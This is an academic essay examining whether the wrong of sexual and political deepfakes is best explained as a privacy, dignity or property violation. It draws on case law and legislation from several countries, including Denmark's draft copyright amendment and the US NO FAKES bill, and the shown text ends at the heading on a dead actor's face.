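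Keren-Paz compares information to genes to explain how a false picture of a real person can breach privacy. Alleles are the different forms of a gene, and "if a certain gene is private, all of its alleles are". Likewise, if a woman's naked body is a private subject, every depiction of it is private, whether or not it is accurate. Privacy is partly meant to prevent any seemingly informed discussion of the subject.

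The analogy is not entirely convincing, because a stranger who guesses which allele someone carries reveals nothing, unlike a laboratory that publishes the person's genetic test. The guess can still draw attention to a subject that the person wanted left alone, and Keren-Paz's argument really rests on this. It changes the interest at stake from secrecy to being let alone. That view of privacy is old and defensible, but it is broad enough to cover a great deal of gossip and speculation. English law can manage the breadth because judges weigh free expression separately.

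Keren-Paz's practical argument is stronger. If people had to sue in privacy over true claims and in defamation over false ones, they would have to reveal whether the claim was true. A gay teenager from a religious family who was threatened with exposure would have to state whether he is gay, possibly in front of his parents, to choose the right lawsuit. If he sued in defamation, he would also be asking the court to treat being gay as a disgrace, which two justices refused to do in *Le Roux v Dey*.

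In 1968 the American scholar Melville Nimmer wrote that a young woman would be no less offended by a published nude photograph that put her face on someone else's body than by a genuine one. Survey evidence mostly supports him. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) found that Americans considered sexual deepfakes about as harmful as genuine images published without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. A ten-country survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) found more support for criminalizing the distribution of genuine images than of fakes, though respondents also strongly condemned the fakes. These surveys measure public attitudes, not harm to victims, and people can consider two acts equally bad without believing that both invade privacy.

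### The face as personal data

European data protection law also covers false information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes a recognizable face. In the *Russmedia* case, someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian website saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. As EU Law Analysis (2025) explains, the EU's Court of Justice held that claims about a person's sex life are sensitive personal data whether or not they are true. The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) also requires the operator of an online marketplace to identify such advertisements before publication and to check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent.

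The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand the correction or erasure of inaccurate data. This rule works strangely for intimate deepfakes. Correcting picture A would mean replacing the invented body with the woman's real one, which would be worse. In picture B, the man could argue that the data is accurate because the picture is truthfully labeled as AI-made. The woman would do better to rely on the rules about consent and sensitive data. The accuracy rule is more useful to the candidate in picture E, whose complaint is that the picture is false. The GDPR might not apply to the man in picture C, because it exempts purely personal or household activity.

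### Liberty and dignity

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the legal historian James Whitman tried to explain differences like these. He argued that Americans mainly associate privacy with liberty, especially freedom from the state in their own homes. The French and Germans associate it with dignity, meaning control over how one appears to others, and they see the press as a major threat. Whitman traced the European idea to laws of honor that once protected aristocrats and were later extended to everyone. Dignity in his sense is therefore still partly about public standing, as honor was.

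One of his examples is the novelist Alexandre Dumas, who had posed for compromising photographs with the actress Adah Isaacs Menken. The photographer tried to sell the pictures and claimed a property right in them, but a Paris court held in 1867 that Dumas could withdraw his consent. The woman in picture C has a similar interest in controlling her image on the dignity view, but on the liberty view the man has the more obvious privacy claim, because enforcing a ban could mean searching his home and computer.

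Goodyear's history suggests that Whitman's contrast is too neat. Warren and Brandeis were Americans deeply concerned with the dignity of people photographed by strangers. Whitman answered that they had tried to bring a continental idea into American law and largely failed. The later narrowing of appropriation to commercial uses supports him, but recent legislation fits his account less well. At least 26 US states penalized making or distributing sexual deepfakes by the time Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, discussed Sobel's article. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers both real and AI-made intimate images.

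European law is mixed too. In a 2009 case about police photographs of a protester, an English judge called the individual the "presumed owner" of facts about his identity, including his image. Moosavian traces this language to Locke, whose idea of self-ownership also influenced early American privacy law. Whitman's contrast describes where each tradition started more reliably than it predicts how a court would treat picture A today.

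### Exposure without secrets

The privacy account best explains the wrong in picture A when it treats that wrong as a loss of control over exposure. This explains why the woman wants the picture removed, not just corrected, and it doesn't make her claim depend on a spotless reputation. In *GYH v Persons Unknown* (2017), a sex worker sued over false allegations about her sexual conduct and health. The case also involved altered intimate images. The judge accepted that she had not given up control of her online identity by discussing some of her work online.

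The privacy account weakens as a picture becomes more obviously invented. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that showed public figures, including a politician and Mother Teresa, in sexual acts, with photographs of their faces on painted bodies. The court sided with the gallery association that had exhibited it, reasoning that viewers could hardly take the painting to address details of the politician's private life. Keren-Paz would extend privacy to fakes that viewers recognize as fake, but admits uncertainty, because a picture that makes no factual claim starts to resemble an opinion or a fantasy.

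Privacy explains the wrong least well when the fake is not sexual. A fabricated picture of someone in a cancer ward might invade privacy, because health is private. Picture E would not, because the UK Supreme Court has said that misconduct in a public role is not normally private information. Kugler and Pace conclude that American law can probably deal with non-sexual deepfakes only through defamation. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated apparently fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many Republican voters disliked. The images misled voters about Trump's politics but exposed nothing he had reason to keep private.

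## Is the wrong a violation of dignity?

On the dignity account, the maker of a picture wrongs the depicted person by treating them as if they had less worth than other people. Trump could object on this ground to the fake pictures of him embracing Fauci without claiming that they revealed a secret or that he had a good reputation.

### Violating a worth that nobody can lose

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that things have a price, meaning that something of equal value can replace them, while persons have a dignity because they can reason about what to do and set their own aims. He concluded that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of his own. Someone who borrows money on a false promise does use the lender merely as a means, because the lender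 can't agree to a plan he doesn't know about.

The woman's neighbors can take away her honor, but neither they nor the man who made picture A can take away her dignity in Kant's sense. The man can still wrong her, because people can violate a right without destroying it. An official who turns a citizen away from a polling station doesn't end her right to vote, and she can complain because she still has it. In the same way, the man ignores the woman's right to decide whether she appears in a sexual scene, but she still has that right.

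According to the philosopher Jean Hampton, a wrongful act can also express a view of the victim's rank, for instance that she is there for others to use, and bystanders may come to share that view. Her worth stays the same, but she appears to have less of it. A court that rules for her publicly rejects that view. Unlike the honor account, this one gives a sex worker the same claim as a devout woman.

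Dignity and honor are still related. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Goodyear discusses, thinks of dignity as a high rank that everyone now holds, with "every man a duke, every woman a queen". Whitman's history of European privacy law has a similar theme. If Waldron is right, courts can keep many of the old remedies for dishonor, such as apologies and corrections, but they have to stop grading victims by social rank or conduct.

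### Germany: from a reader's letter to a deepfake bill

Germany's constitution of 1949 begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice combined this guarantee with the right to develop one's personality freely, and recognized a general personality right that citizens can enforce against one another. In that case, a lawyer had written to a newspaper on behalf of a client, the former Nazi economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, to demand a correction. The newspaper printed a shortened version among its readers' letters. This made the lawyer seem to be giving his own opinion rather than acting for a client, though it revealed no secret.

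In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for an amateur show rider whose photograph a company had used to advertise a tonic for sexual potency. A lower court had based his damages on the fee he could have charged. The Federal Court rejected that reasoning because it implied he would have agreed for enough money, but let him keep 10,000 marks as compensation for the humiliation. In 1973 the Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a journalist had invented.

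A 2005 decision by the Constitutional Court comes closest to a case about AI-made images. A business magazine had put the head of Ron Sommer, a former chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and slightly distorted his face. The court held that people have no right to appear only as they would like, but they do have a right against the publication of a manipulated photograph that passes for a true likeness. Readers could see that the picture was a montage, but not that the face had been altered.

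The same right covers voices. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro's *Copyright or personality rights* (2026) describes a Berlin case in which a YouTube channel used an AI imitation of the dubbing artist Manfred Lehmann's voice. The court considered it irrelevant that a machine had produced the voice, because much of the audience would think Lehmann had authorized the videos.

German criminal law is narrower. Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026) find that the existing image offenses leave gaps in the protection of sexual self-determination. One offense applies only if the victim was in a home or a similarly protected room when someone took the picture. The woman in picture A posted her photograph on a profile page, and the bedroom in the fake doesn't exist.

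Lawmakers have proposed two ways to fill the gap. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved a bill in 2024 and introduced it again after it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term (Teichmann 2025). The bill, printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025), treats deepfakes in general as violations of personality rights. The federal government's draft handles sexual deepfakes separately. According to a later Bundestag paper, it puts them in section 184k of the criminal code, which covers both making and spreading them. That section belongs to the chapter on crimes against sexual self-determination, so the government's draft protects a more specific interest than personality in general.

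The cabinet adopted a revised bill in October 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt*, 2026). According to Köver (*Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*, 2026), the revision added offenses for running fake accounts and for viewing rape videos online, as well as a right to have criminal content deleted. Parliament must still vote on the bill before it can become law.

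### Spain and China: separate rights under one principle

Spain's Organic Act 1/1982 protects honor, privacy and one's own image. The Constitutional Court treats privacy and image as separate rights, so a woman can win a case about her image without proving that the picture was intimate. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro explain that the act covers "neutral" photographs, which show an identifiable person but nothing private. This helps the woman in picture D because a judge doesn't have to decide whether hair is private before finding that the man used her image without permission.

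A label is no defense under the act, so picture B remains unlawful. The act allows caricatures of public figures, but in 2010 the Constitutional Court saw little public interest in manipulated photographs that put a person's face on a naked or half-naked body. Once a claimant proves an infringement, the law presumes non-financial damage, and the defendant can't rebut it. This fits the idea that the wrong lies in the treatment itself. But the Spanish courts also consider consequences, since the amount of compensation depends on how far the picture spread and how it affected the person's life.

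Spanish criminal law includes a similar idea. After boys in the town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude pictures of girls they knew, a youth court in 2024 gave 15 minors a year's probation for child pornography offenses and for offenses against the girls' "moral integrity". Spain's constitution protects moral integrity in the same article that prohibits torture and degrading treatment.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights. Article 1019 prohibits infringing someone's right to their likeness by defacing the likeness or forging it with information technology. It also generally requires consent to make, use or publish a likeness, which on its face would cover picture C. The earlier law had prohibited only uses for profit. A related article extends the protection to voices.

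The Beijing Internet Court showed the limits of the right to one's likeness in a 2024 case about a face-swapping app. The app's operator had used a woman's videos as templates and replaced her face with the faces of its users. The court held that this did not infringe her likeness, because viewers could no longer recognize her, but did infringe her rights over her personal information. A performer whose body appears under someone else's face might get a similar ruling.

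The code grounds these rights in "personal liberty and personal dignity". The phrase echoes the constitution of 1982, which was adopted after the public humiliations of the Cultural Revolution and whose article on dignity also prohibits insult, defamation and false accusation. "Dignity" here isn't necessarily Kantian, and much of what it protects would fall under honor elsewhere.

### De Ruiter: why the face matters

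The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, applies Kant's rule directly. She does not think deepfakes are always wrong, since the technology can restore a voice lost to illness. Whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the depicted person would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The first consideration is the most distinctive. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a woman against her will uses her as an instrument for his own desires.

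An obvious reply is that the man uses a photograph, not the woman, and that a novelist who bases a foolish character on a neighbor also uses that person without asking. De Ruiter admits that Kant doesn't help much here, because he identified a person mainly with the will, which seems unaffected by what happens to image data. She therefore adds the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are bodies, rather than having them. Others know a person through the face and voice, and people know themselves partly through how others respond. One of her examples is Kate, who found her face in a sex video and described a desperate urge to say "That's not me!", which people don't usually need to say about a character in a novel.

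De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. This right prohibits others from manipulating their face or voice in highly realistic footage they would object to, though it doesn't let them control everything others show of them. The prohibition covers pictures A, D and E, including the fake bribe that privacy could not explain.

The right seems too wide because politicians would object to much realistic satire, and de Ruiter's formula has no clear exception for it, though her questions about deception and intent might supply one. The right also seems too narrow because it leaves out crude pictures. The montage in *Le Roux v Dey* fooled nobody, but two judges still found that it injured the deputy principal's dignitas.

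### Rini and Cohen: domination and forced denials

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) describes how men on Reddit ordered sexual deepfakes by specifying an actress and an act, and calls this virtual domination. The men wanted a particular woman, often a celebrity but sometimes a former girlfriend, to do whatever they said, and the software let them act this out. This explains why an invented woman would not have satisfied them, and why it matters little that everyone knew the videos were fake.

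Rini and Cohen also describe a harm that applies to non-sexual fakes. According to an old and probably false story, Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumor that an opponent had sex with pigs. Johnson supposedly said that nobody would believe it, but the man would have to deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can also force someone to speak on a humiliating subject, and that this is a harm even if everyone accepts the denial. They call it illocutionary harm, from the philosophical term for what a person does in saying something. The candidate in picture E suffers this harm when reporters ask about the bribe.

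This is a harm, but it does not by itself show that someone has acted wrongly, since an honest reporter who asks about a genuine bribe also forces a candidate to answer. Rini and Cohen say the pressure must be illegitimate, which it is here because someone made up the evidence. Their account still needs a reason why fabrication wrongs the candidate, such as de Ruiter's.

### Subordination and sexual autonomy

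Some feminist writers object that these accounts treat each picture as a private wrong between two people. Mahr argues in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (2026) that such images are often made mainly to assert power over a woman, not to convince anyone that she took part in the scene. Mahr calls this visual coercion. The DeepNude app, which appeared in 2019, produced convincing nudes only of women because its developers assumed the viewers would be men and trained it only on women's bodies.

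On this view, picture A literally violates equal worth, because it helps keep women as a group in a lower position. The philosopher Carl Öhman similarly argued that a sexual deepfake of an actress belongs to a system of oppression in a way that one of a male politician does not. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, replies that a rich, straight, white man would also be a victim if someone made such a video of him. Oppression can make the wrong more serious and explain why it is so common, but it can't fully explain the wrong. Kirkpatrick's reply seems right, and it is compatible with most of Mahr's case, since she is mainly interested in the pattern.

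The sexual autonomy account explains the individual wrong more directly. Each person has a right to decide whether and how to take part in anything sexual, and the man in picture A made that decision for the woman. The law already protects sexual autonomy against people who touch nobody. A voyeur uses a woman sexually without her knowledge, and a man who exposes himself makes a stranger part of his sexual act. These cases count against a skeptic's objection that the man in picture A involved the woman in nothing, since he never touched her and the scene never took place. Picture A resembles the voyeur's case, except that the man invents what he looks at. Sexual autonomy is a more definite standard than dignity, but it can't explain picture E, and it applies to picture D only if the man's purpose was sexual.

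### Goodyear's broader use of the word

Goodyear uses "dignity" to name several connected harms. A deepfake takes away a person's control over how they present themselves. This can damage their reputation, which can leave them ashamed and isolated. One of his examples is a high school athletic director in Maryland who made a fake recording of the principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs. The school briefly suspended the principal.

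Goodyear argues that lawyers who treat these harms as separate categories miss how one leads to another. He also writes that dignity is innate and "lost through social interactions", but a Kantian would deny that it can be lost. His concept of dignity is closer to Post's, and it partly depends on how far a picture departs from what a community accepts. This dependence brings back the honor account's bias toward conventional victims. Goodyear partly avoids the bias by saying that an unauthorized picture undermines a sex worker's autonomy too. Her loss of control explains the wrong without reference to reputation or shame.

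He also thinks the law should target distribution, since most of these harms occur only when others see the picture. This follows from his definition. If the wrong consists in using a person merely as a means, it is much less obvious that the law should apply only once the picture is shared.

### Is the idea too vague?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in 2003. Goodyear cites a study that found more than 900 US Supreme Court opinions using the word, in many senses. *Searching for a Theoretical Basis of Defamation Law*, a book chapter about English law, discusses a similar complaint by the scholars Michael Rosen and Christopher McCrudden, who regard the word as a placeholder in ideological fights about other things.

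The chapter answers with the philosopher Suzy Killmister's idea that people who can't agree on what dignity is can often agree on when someone has violated it. This works for picture A, which almost everyone condemns, but not for satire. In 1987 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a cartoonist's conviction for drawing the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauß as a pig copulating with pigs in judges' robes. The court held that artistic freedom could not justify the drawings' attack on the core of his dignity. A year later the US Supreme Court protected the equally obscene parody in *Hustler v. Falwell*. Neither court thought readers would take the scene as fact.

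A better reply is that judges rarely have to apply dignity on its own. Spain's act gives them a list of specific rights with exceptions, and German judges usually apply the personality right, which they can weigh against free expression. Dignity explains why these rules exist but doesn't decide each case. This approach can fail, as in the cartoon case, because German law does not allow judges to weigh dignity itself against anything. Once they find that a picture violates it, the speaker has no defense left.

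### Can dignity override the person it protects?

In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on a nightclub event in which customers threw a man with dwarfism onto a mattress. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, wore protective equipment, was paid and wanted to keep the job. The court held that the event violated human dignity regardless of his consent. Germany's Federal Administrative Court had reasoned the same way in 1981 about women who performed in peep shows. A government could use this reasoning to ban sexual pictures that a woman makes of herself. Kant's views would give her little defense, because he thought that people have duties to themselves and condemned selling the sexual use of one's own body.

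Modern defenders mostly abandon this part of Kant. The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish dignity as a constraint on people's choices from dignity as the power to make them. On the second version, others respect a woman's dignity by respecting her decision, whether she says yes or no. De Ruiter mostly takes this second view. She does describe one deepfake that is wrong despite consent, but its victims are not the person who consented. In her example, an extremist politician agrees to let his team have a fake recording made to stir up ethnic hatred.

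Rini and Cohen add that one can condemn deepfakes without settling the feminist debate about pornography. Those who defend pornography usually do so because the performers chose to take part, and this defense doesn't cover a woman who was put in a deepfake without her consent. Kirkpatrick tests this with a harder case, in which someone uses a body double and AI to make a frame-by-frame copy of a scene that an actor performed and published. The copy reveals nothing new and gives no false idea of what the actor does. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, because consent to one performance does not give other people the authority to produce more. In much the same way, a creditor wrongs a debtor by forging a check for exactly the sum owed.

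Consent settles much of the question, but dignity also affects how much of their future say people can give away. Under Spain's act, nobody can waive or transfer the right to their own image, and people who consent to a particular use can withdraw that consent at any time, though they may have to compensate the other side. A performer who licensed an AI version of herself at 20 could end the arrangement at 30, even if the contract said it lasted forever. The drawback is that a company will offer her less for a license she can cancel.

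## Is the wrong the taking of something you own?

On the property account, a person owns her likeness, and making a fake picture of her is like crossing her field without asking. This account would let a performer sell an irrevocable license to an AI version of herself.

A landowner can sue a trespasser who didn't damage any crops. Axelsson writes in *Owning the Self* that a right of this kind, which Denmark has proposed, would let people claim compensation without showing harm to their reputation. The woman in picture A wouldn't have to prove what her neighbors now think of her or describe her distress to a judge. She might also be able to license her face to an advertiser, leave it to her children, and report the picture the same way film studios report pirated films.

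Unlike a field, a face can be used by two people at once, so the man in picture A leaves the woman with the face she had before. The same is true of a novel, which a pirate can copy without taking it away from the author. Copyright law deals with this by giving the owner control over use instead of possession. A more serious difficulty is that ownership can't explain why almost everyone thinks picture A is much worse than a toothpaste advertisement that uses the woman's face without permission. Ownership can explain why both are wrong, since both use her property without permission. But the company might even owe her more than the man does, because advertisers pay for faces and the man earned nothing.

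### From privacy to property in the United States

The American right of publicity began as a privacy right. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 posters. The decision was so unpopular that the state legislature soon banned advertisers from using a living person's name or picture without written consent.

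Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance* (1905). The insurer had published a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an artist, beside a picture of a sickly man, and falsely claimed that Pavesich had bought its insurance. The judges held that he could sue for invasion of privacy. They wrote that a man whose face is used in advertising against his will is like a slave, a comparison closer to the dignity account than to the property account.

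The idea of a tradable right came half a century later, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Baseball players had given one company the exclusive right to print their pictures on its cards, and a rival then obtained permission from some of the same players. If the players had only a right not to suffer embarrassment, they could promise not to sue the first company, but they could not give it a right to enforce against the second. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a federal appeals court solved this problem by recognizing a separate "right of publicity." Judge Jerome Frank observed that many famous people don't mind seeing their faces in advertisements and would feel deprived only if the payments stopped.

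The US Supreme Court has decided one case about the right, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act. The court compared his interest to a patent or copyright, which rewards people for their work. This reasoning suits a performer better than the woman in picture A, who has not built up an act. Federal judges in California later extended the right to imitated voices. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler had declined to sing in a car commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her voice, which an AI model could now do.

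Elvis Presley's case did much to shape Tennessee's version. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that his right of publicity had ended with his death, and in 1984 the state legislature made such rights inheritable. The ELVIS Act of 2024 (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) added voices, including simulated ones, and extended liability beyond advertising. It also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. A general image model probably falls outside that wording, but a model trained to sing like one musician may fall within it. A record company can sue on behalf of a musician with whom it has an exclusive contract.

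The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, when members of the House introduced a matching bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would give everyone, famous or not, control over highly realistic computer-made replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Labeling a replica as AI-made would not be a defense, so the bill could cover picture B.

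NO FAKES treats the right as property but restricts its sale. A living person could license a replica, but the right itself could be transferred only after death. An adult's license could last at most ten years and would need a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These limits respond to a long-running worry that the American approach might let people sell control of their own faces.

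### Denmark's bill, step by step

Denmark's proposal attracted attention because it would use the Copyright Act to protect everyone's face and voice. On June 26, 2025, the government and several other parties agreed on two protections. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, one covers realistic digital imitations of anyone's personal characteristics, such as appearance and voice, and the other covers imitations of artists' performances. A public consultation ran from July 7 to August 21, according to the database Digital Policy Alert.

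The Danish government missed two start dates for its proposal. The first, March 31, 2026, appears in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), a translation from a European association of performers' organizations. The second, July 1, appears in the version Denmark sent to the European Commission. The Commission commented on that version in February, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), which still described it as a proposal in June.

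On October 8, 2026, a new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the new year, and that its main aim is to make platforms remove illegal imitations quickly. Parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). These October reports are firmer evidence of the bill's status than *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, a sponsored article of December 7 in which the lawyer Olson (2026) uses the word "law". Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) had used the same word in March for a draft that then missed its date.

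The general protection in the version sent to the Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would bar anyone from making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. "Realistic" means that people might confuse the imitation with a genuine recording or photograph. They might still do so if the imitation had discreet elf ears, but perhaps not if it had neon green skin and pink eyes. The protection would not cover a digital portrait that looks like a painting.

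This test makes the draft narrower than its property form suggests. The draft covers picture A if viewers could take it for a photograph, and it also covers picture D, as Spain's act does. It probably doesn't cover picture B because, according to the draft's notes, a clear statement that an imitation is digital would normally remove the risk of confusion. The woman in picture B would then lose this claim because the man was honest about using AI, whereas a homeowner can still object to a trespasser who announces himself. The draft doesn't cover picture C because the man never makes it public. Pictures B and C may still be crimes, since Denmark's criminal code already punishes people who improperly manipulate someone's appearance in sexual material, even if they only produce it.

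The draft is broader in other respects. It doesn't require the publisher to have intended harm, and someone who carelessly shares a picture can be liable. The publisher has to prove that the depicted person consented. The remedies are compensation and removal, and breaching the general protection carries no criminal penalty.

Satire, parody and criticism of the powerful are exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The draft's example is a fake video of a police chief encouraging vigilantes. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the October bill keeps this structure. The Danish think tank Justitia pointed out that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", and a parliamentary question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU)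 Alm. del* takes up this concern. Unless the picture was obviously a joke, the candidate in picture E would probably win, because an accusation of bribery could end his career.

Stampe's own experience shows how hard the line is to draw. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that seeing her face and body manipulated this way was deeply intrusive, even if the video carried the word "satire" at the end or appeared on a satirical page. Her bill might well permit that video. She also objected to being made into someone she is not, an objection that has little to do with ownership.

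### Why this is not copyright in the strict sense

Copyright protects original works that express their author's own intellectual choices. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Karttunen explains that a face or voice alone is not such a work, because nobody created it. If someone photographs a woman, the copyright normally belongs to the photographer. Karttunen adds that the Danish authorities don't claim to be giving citizens a new copyright. She describes their proposal as an attempt to supplement, and perhaps codify, personality rights that Danish courts already recognize.

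Verfassungsblog instead describes the right as new intellectual property, modeled on the rights that performers and broadcasters have alongside copyright, and argues that the change could make voice and appearance transferable. The draft's rules on ordinary people's faces only partly support this. People can pass on the right to use an imitation by agreement, but their consent must be specific and informed, and they can withdraw it for future publications at any time, subject to contract law. This is closer to Spain's act than to a sale of land. The draft also excludes faces from the collective licensing that copyright organizations use for music, on the ground that personal characteristics are too closely tied to personality.

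Critics have asked why Denmark's proposed rules belong in the Copyright Act. In a question published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a member of parliament cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who thinks Denmark has chosen the wrong legal framework. The member asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox of using copyright, which traditionally helps people share creative work in exchange for payment, to stop sharing.

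The government's answer in the draft is partly practical. AI imitations often draw on photographs, films and songs that the Copyright Act already covers. A clear right also makes it easier to use the EU's Digital Services Act, under which platforms must deal with notices about illegal content. Karttunen explains that a notice must include a precise and well-supported reason why the content is illegal. It is simpler to write "this is a realistic imitation of me, and I didn't consent" than to argue that a picture is defamatory. But the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a platform could block a picture there and leave it visible in Sweden.

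### Copyright complaints and fast removal

An experiment on the social network X suggests that the type of complaint can greatly affect whether a platform removes an image. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of women who did not exist. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others during more than three weeks of observation.

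American law gives platforms a strong reason to treat the two complaints differently. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks paying damages for its users' infringement. When the researchers ran their experiment, X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a report about an intimate image. Another statute, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what users post but makes an exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), one court let a television presenter use the exception after her photograph appeared in a dating advertisement. A person's ability to sue a platform can therefore depend on whether a state treats a face as intellectual property.

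The experiment was small, covered one platform and used invented women, so the reports lacked the urgency an identifiable victim could add. It also took place before the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid notice, so the results don't show how X would respond to the same reports now. They do support the idea that platforms act when the law sets a deadline and a penalty, but the Act provides both without treating anyone's body as property. Such a deadline is the better solution for the woman in picture A, because she could use a copyright notice only if she owned the rights to the photograph that the man altered, for example because she had taken it herself. If a friend took it, the friend might own the rights instead.

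### Indian orders that combine the accounts

India has no statute on the right of publicity. Its courts have built the right from other sources, including a 1994 judgment in which the Supreme Court described using someone's name or likeness in advertising without consent as an invasion of privacy. Since 2023, film stars and singers have obtained orders from the High Courts in Delhi and Bombay against AI imitations, unofficial merchandise and fake endorsements. Many are interim orders, which judges can make before hearing every defendant, and some apply to people whom the celebrity can't yet identify.

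The orders rarely separate the interests they protect. When the Delhi High Court ruled for the actor Anil Kapoor in 2023, it relied on his privacy but also described endorsements as a major source of a celebrity's livelihood. In 2025 the same court protected the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan against items including printed mugs and AI-made sexual images. It reasoned that unauthorized use of a famous person's identity can cause commercial loss and also affect the right to live with dignity.

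This combination is convenient because a judge can stop the mugs and the sexual images in one order without deciding whether the same thing is wrong with both. But a seller who puts an actress on a mug has at most taken some of her income, and a judge who calls that an attack on her dignity makes fan art or a joke T-shirt harder to defend. The Kapoor order did leave room for genuine criticism, satire and parody.

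The singer Arijit Singh's 2024 case in Bombay shows why money alone can't explain these claims. Singh objected to AI tools that let users generate songs in his voice, and the court noted that he had deliberately avoided endorsing brands. A court that considered only lost sales would have found little to compensate. His objection makes more sense if he has a right to keep his voice off the market. The property account can explain that right only by treating refusal to sell as one of the owner's powers.

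### Owning a face and losing it

The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman made the best-known criticism of treating the right of publicity as property in *The Right of Publicity* (2018). She argues that the right grew out of privacy and originally protected private citizens as well as celebrities, and that later making it transferable property put people at risk of losing control of their own identities. If a person can sell the right, a record company can demand it as a condition of a contract, a former spouse can claim a share and a creditor can try to seize it.

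A civil jury held O.J. Simpson liable for the death of Ron Goldman, and in 2006 Goldman's father asked a California court to transfer Simpson's publicity rights to him to help pay the judgment. The court refused the transfer, which would have let the father decide where another living man's face appeared. The refusal is hard to explain under a strict property account, since courts regularly order debtors to hand over houses and shares.

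People with little bargaining power face a more common version of this risk. During the 2023 actors' strike, the American actors' union accused film studios of proposing to scan background performers for one day's pay and then use the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. The final agreement required consent and payment for such replicas. But a background actor who needs the day's work can't easily refuse a broad clause, and if she owns her face, the studio can ask her to sign it away.

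Defenders of property reply that companies were buying the use of faces long before anyone called them property, and that a clear right gives performers something to bargain with. Verfassungsblog adds that a digital replica differs from the body, so people can license this outer "shell" without selling themselves. This reply works fairly well for a singer who licenses a voice model for one album, but less well for the woman in picture A, who is distressed because people connect the shell with her. Verfassungsblog accepts that personality rights suit sexual deepfakes better. NO FAKES and the Danish draft also address the worry about sale by limiting what people can sell. These limits are sensible, but they come from the idea that a face is part of a person, so accepting any of them means accepting part of Rothman's argument.

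A second criticism is that ordinary people would gain little. In 2011 Facebook users sued the company for showing their names and profile pictures to friends in advertisements for products they had "liked". A federal judge accepted that ordinary users could have a commercial interest in their own endorsements, because friends trust them. The settlement paid each claimant 15 dollars. A court that awarded the woman in picture A a fair license fee would be assuming that she would have agreed for enough money, as the lower court assumed in the German show rider's case.

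Legislators can avoid that result by setting a minimum sum, as NO FAKES does, or by giving the right to everyone, famous or not. Such a right would help the woman obtain removal and some compensation. But if there is no market for her face, the minimum sum no longer measures what the man took and works more like a penalty for ignoring her refusal.

### Picture F: who owns a dead actor's face?

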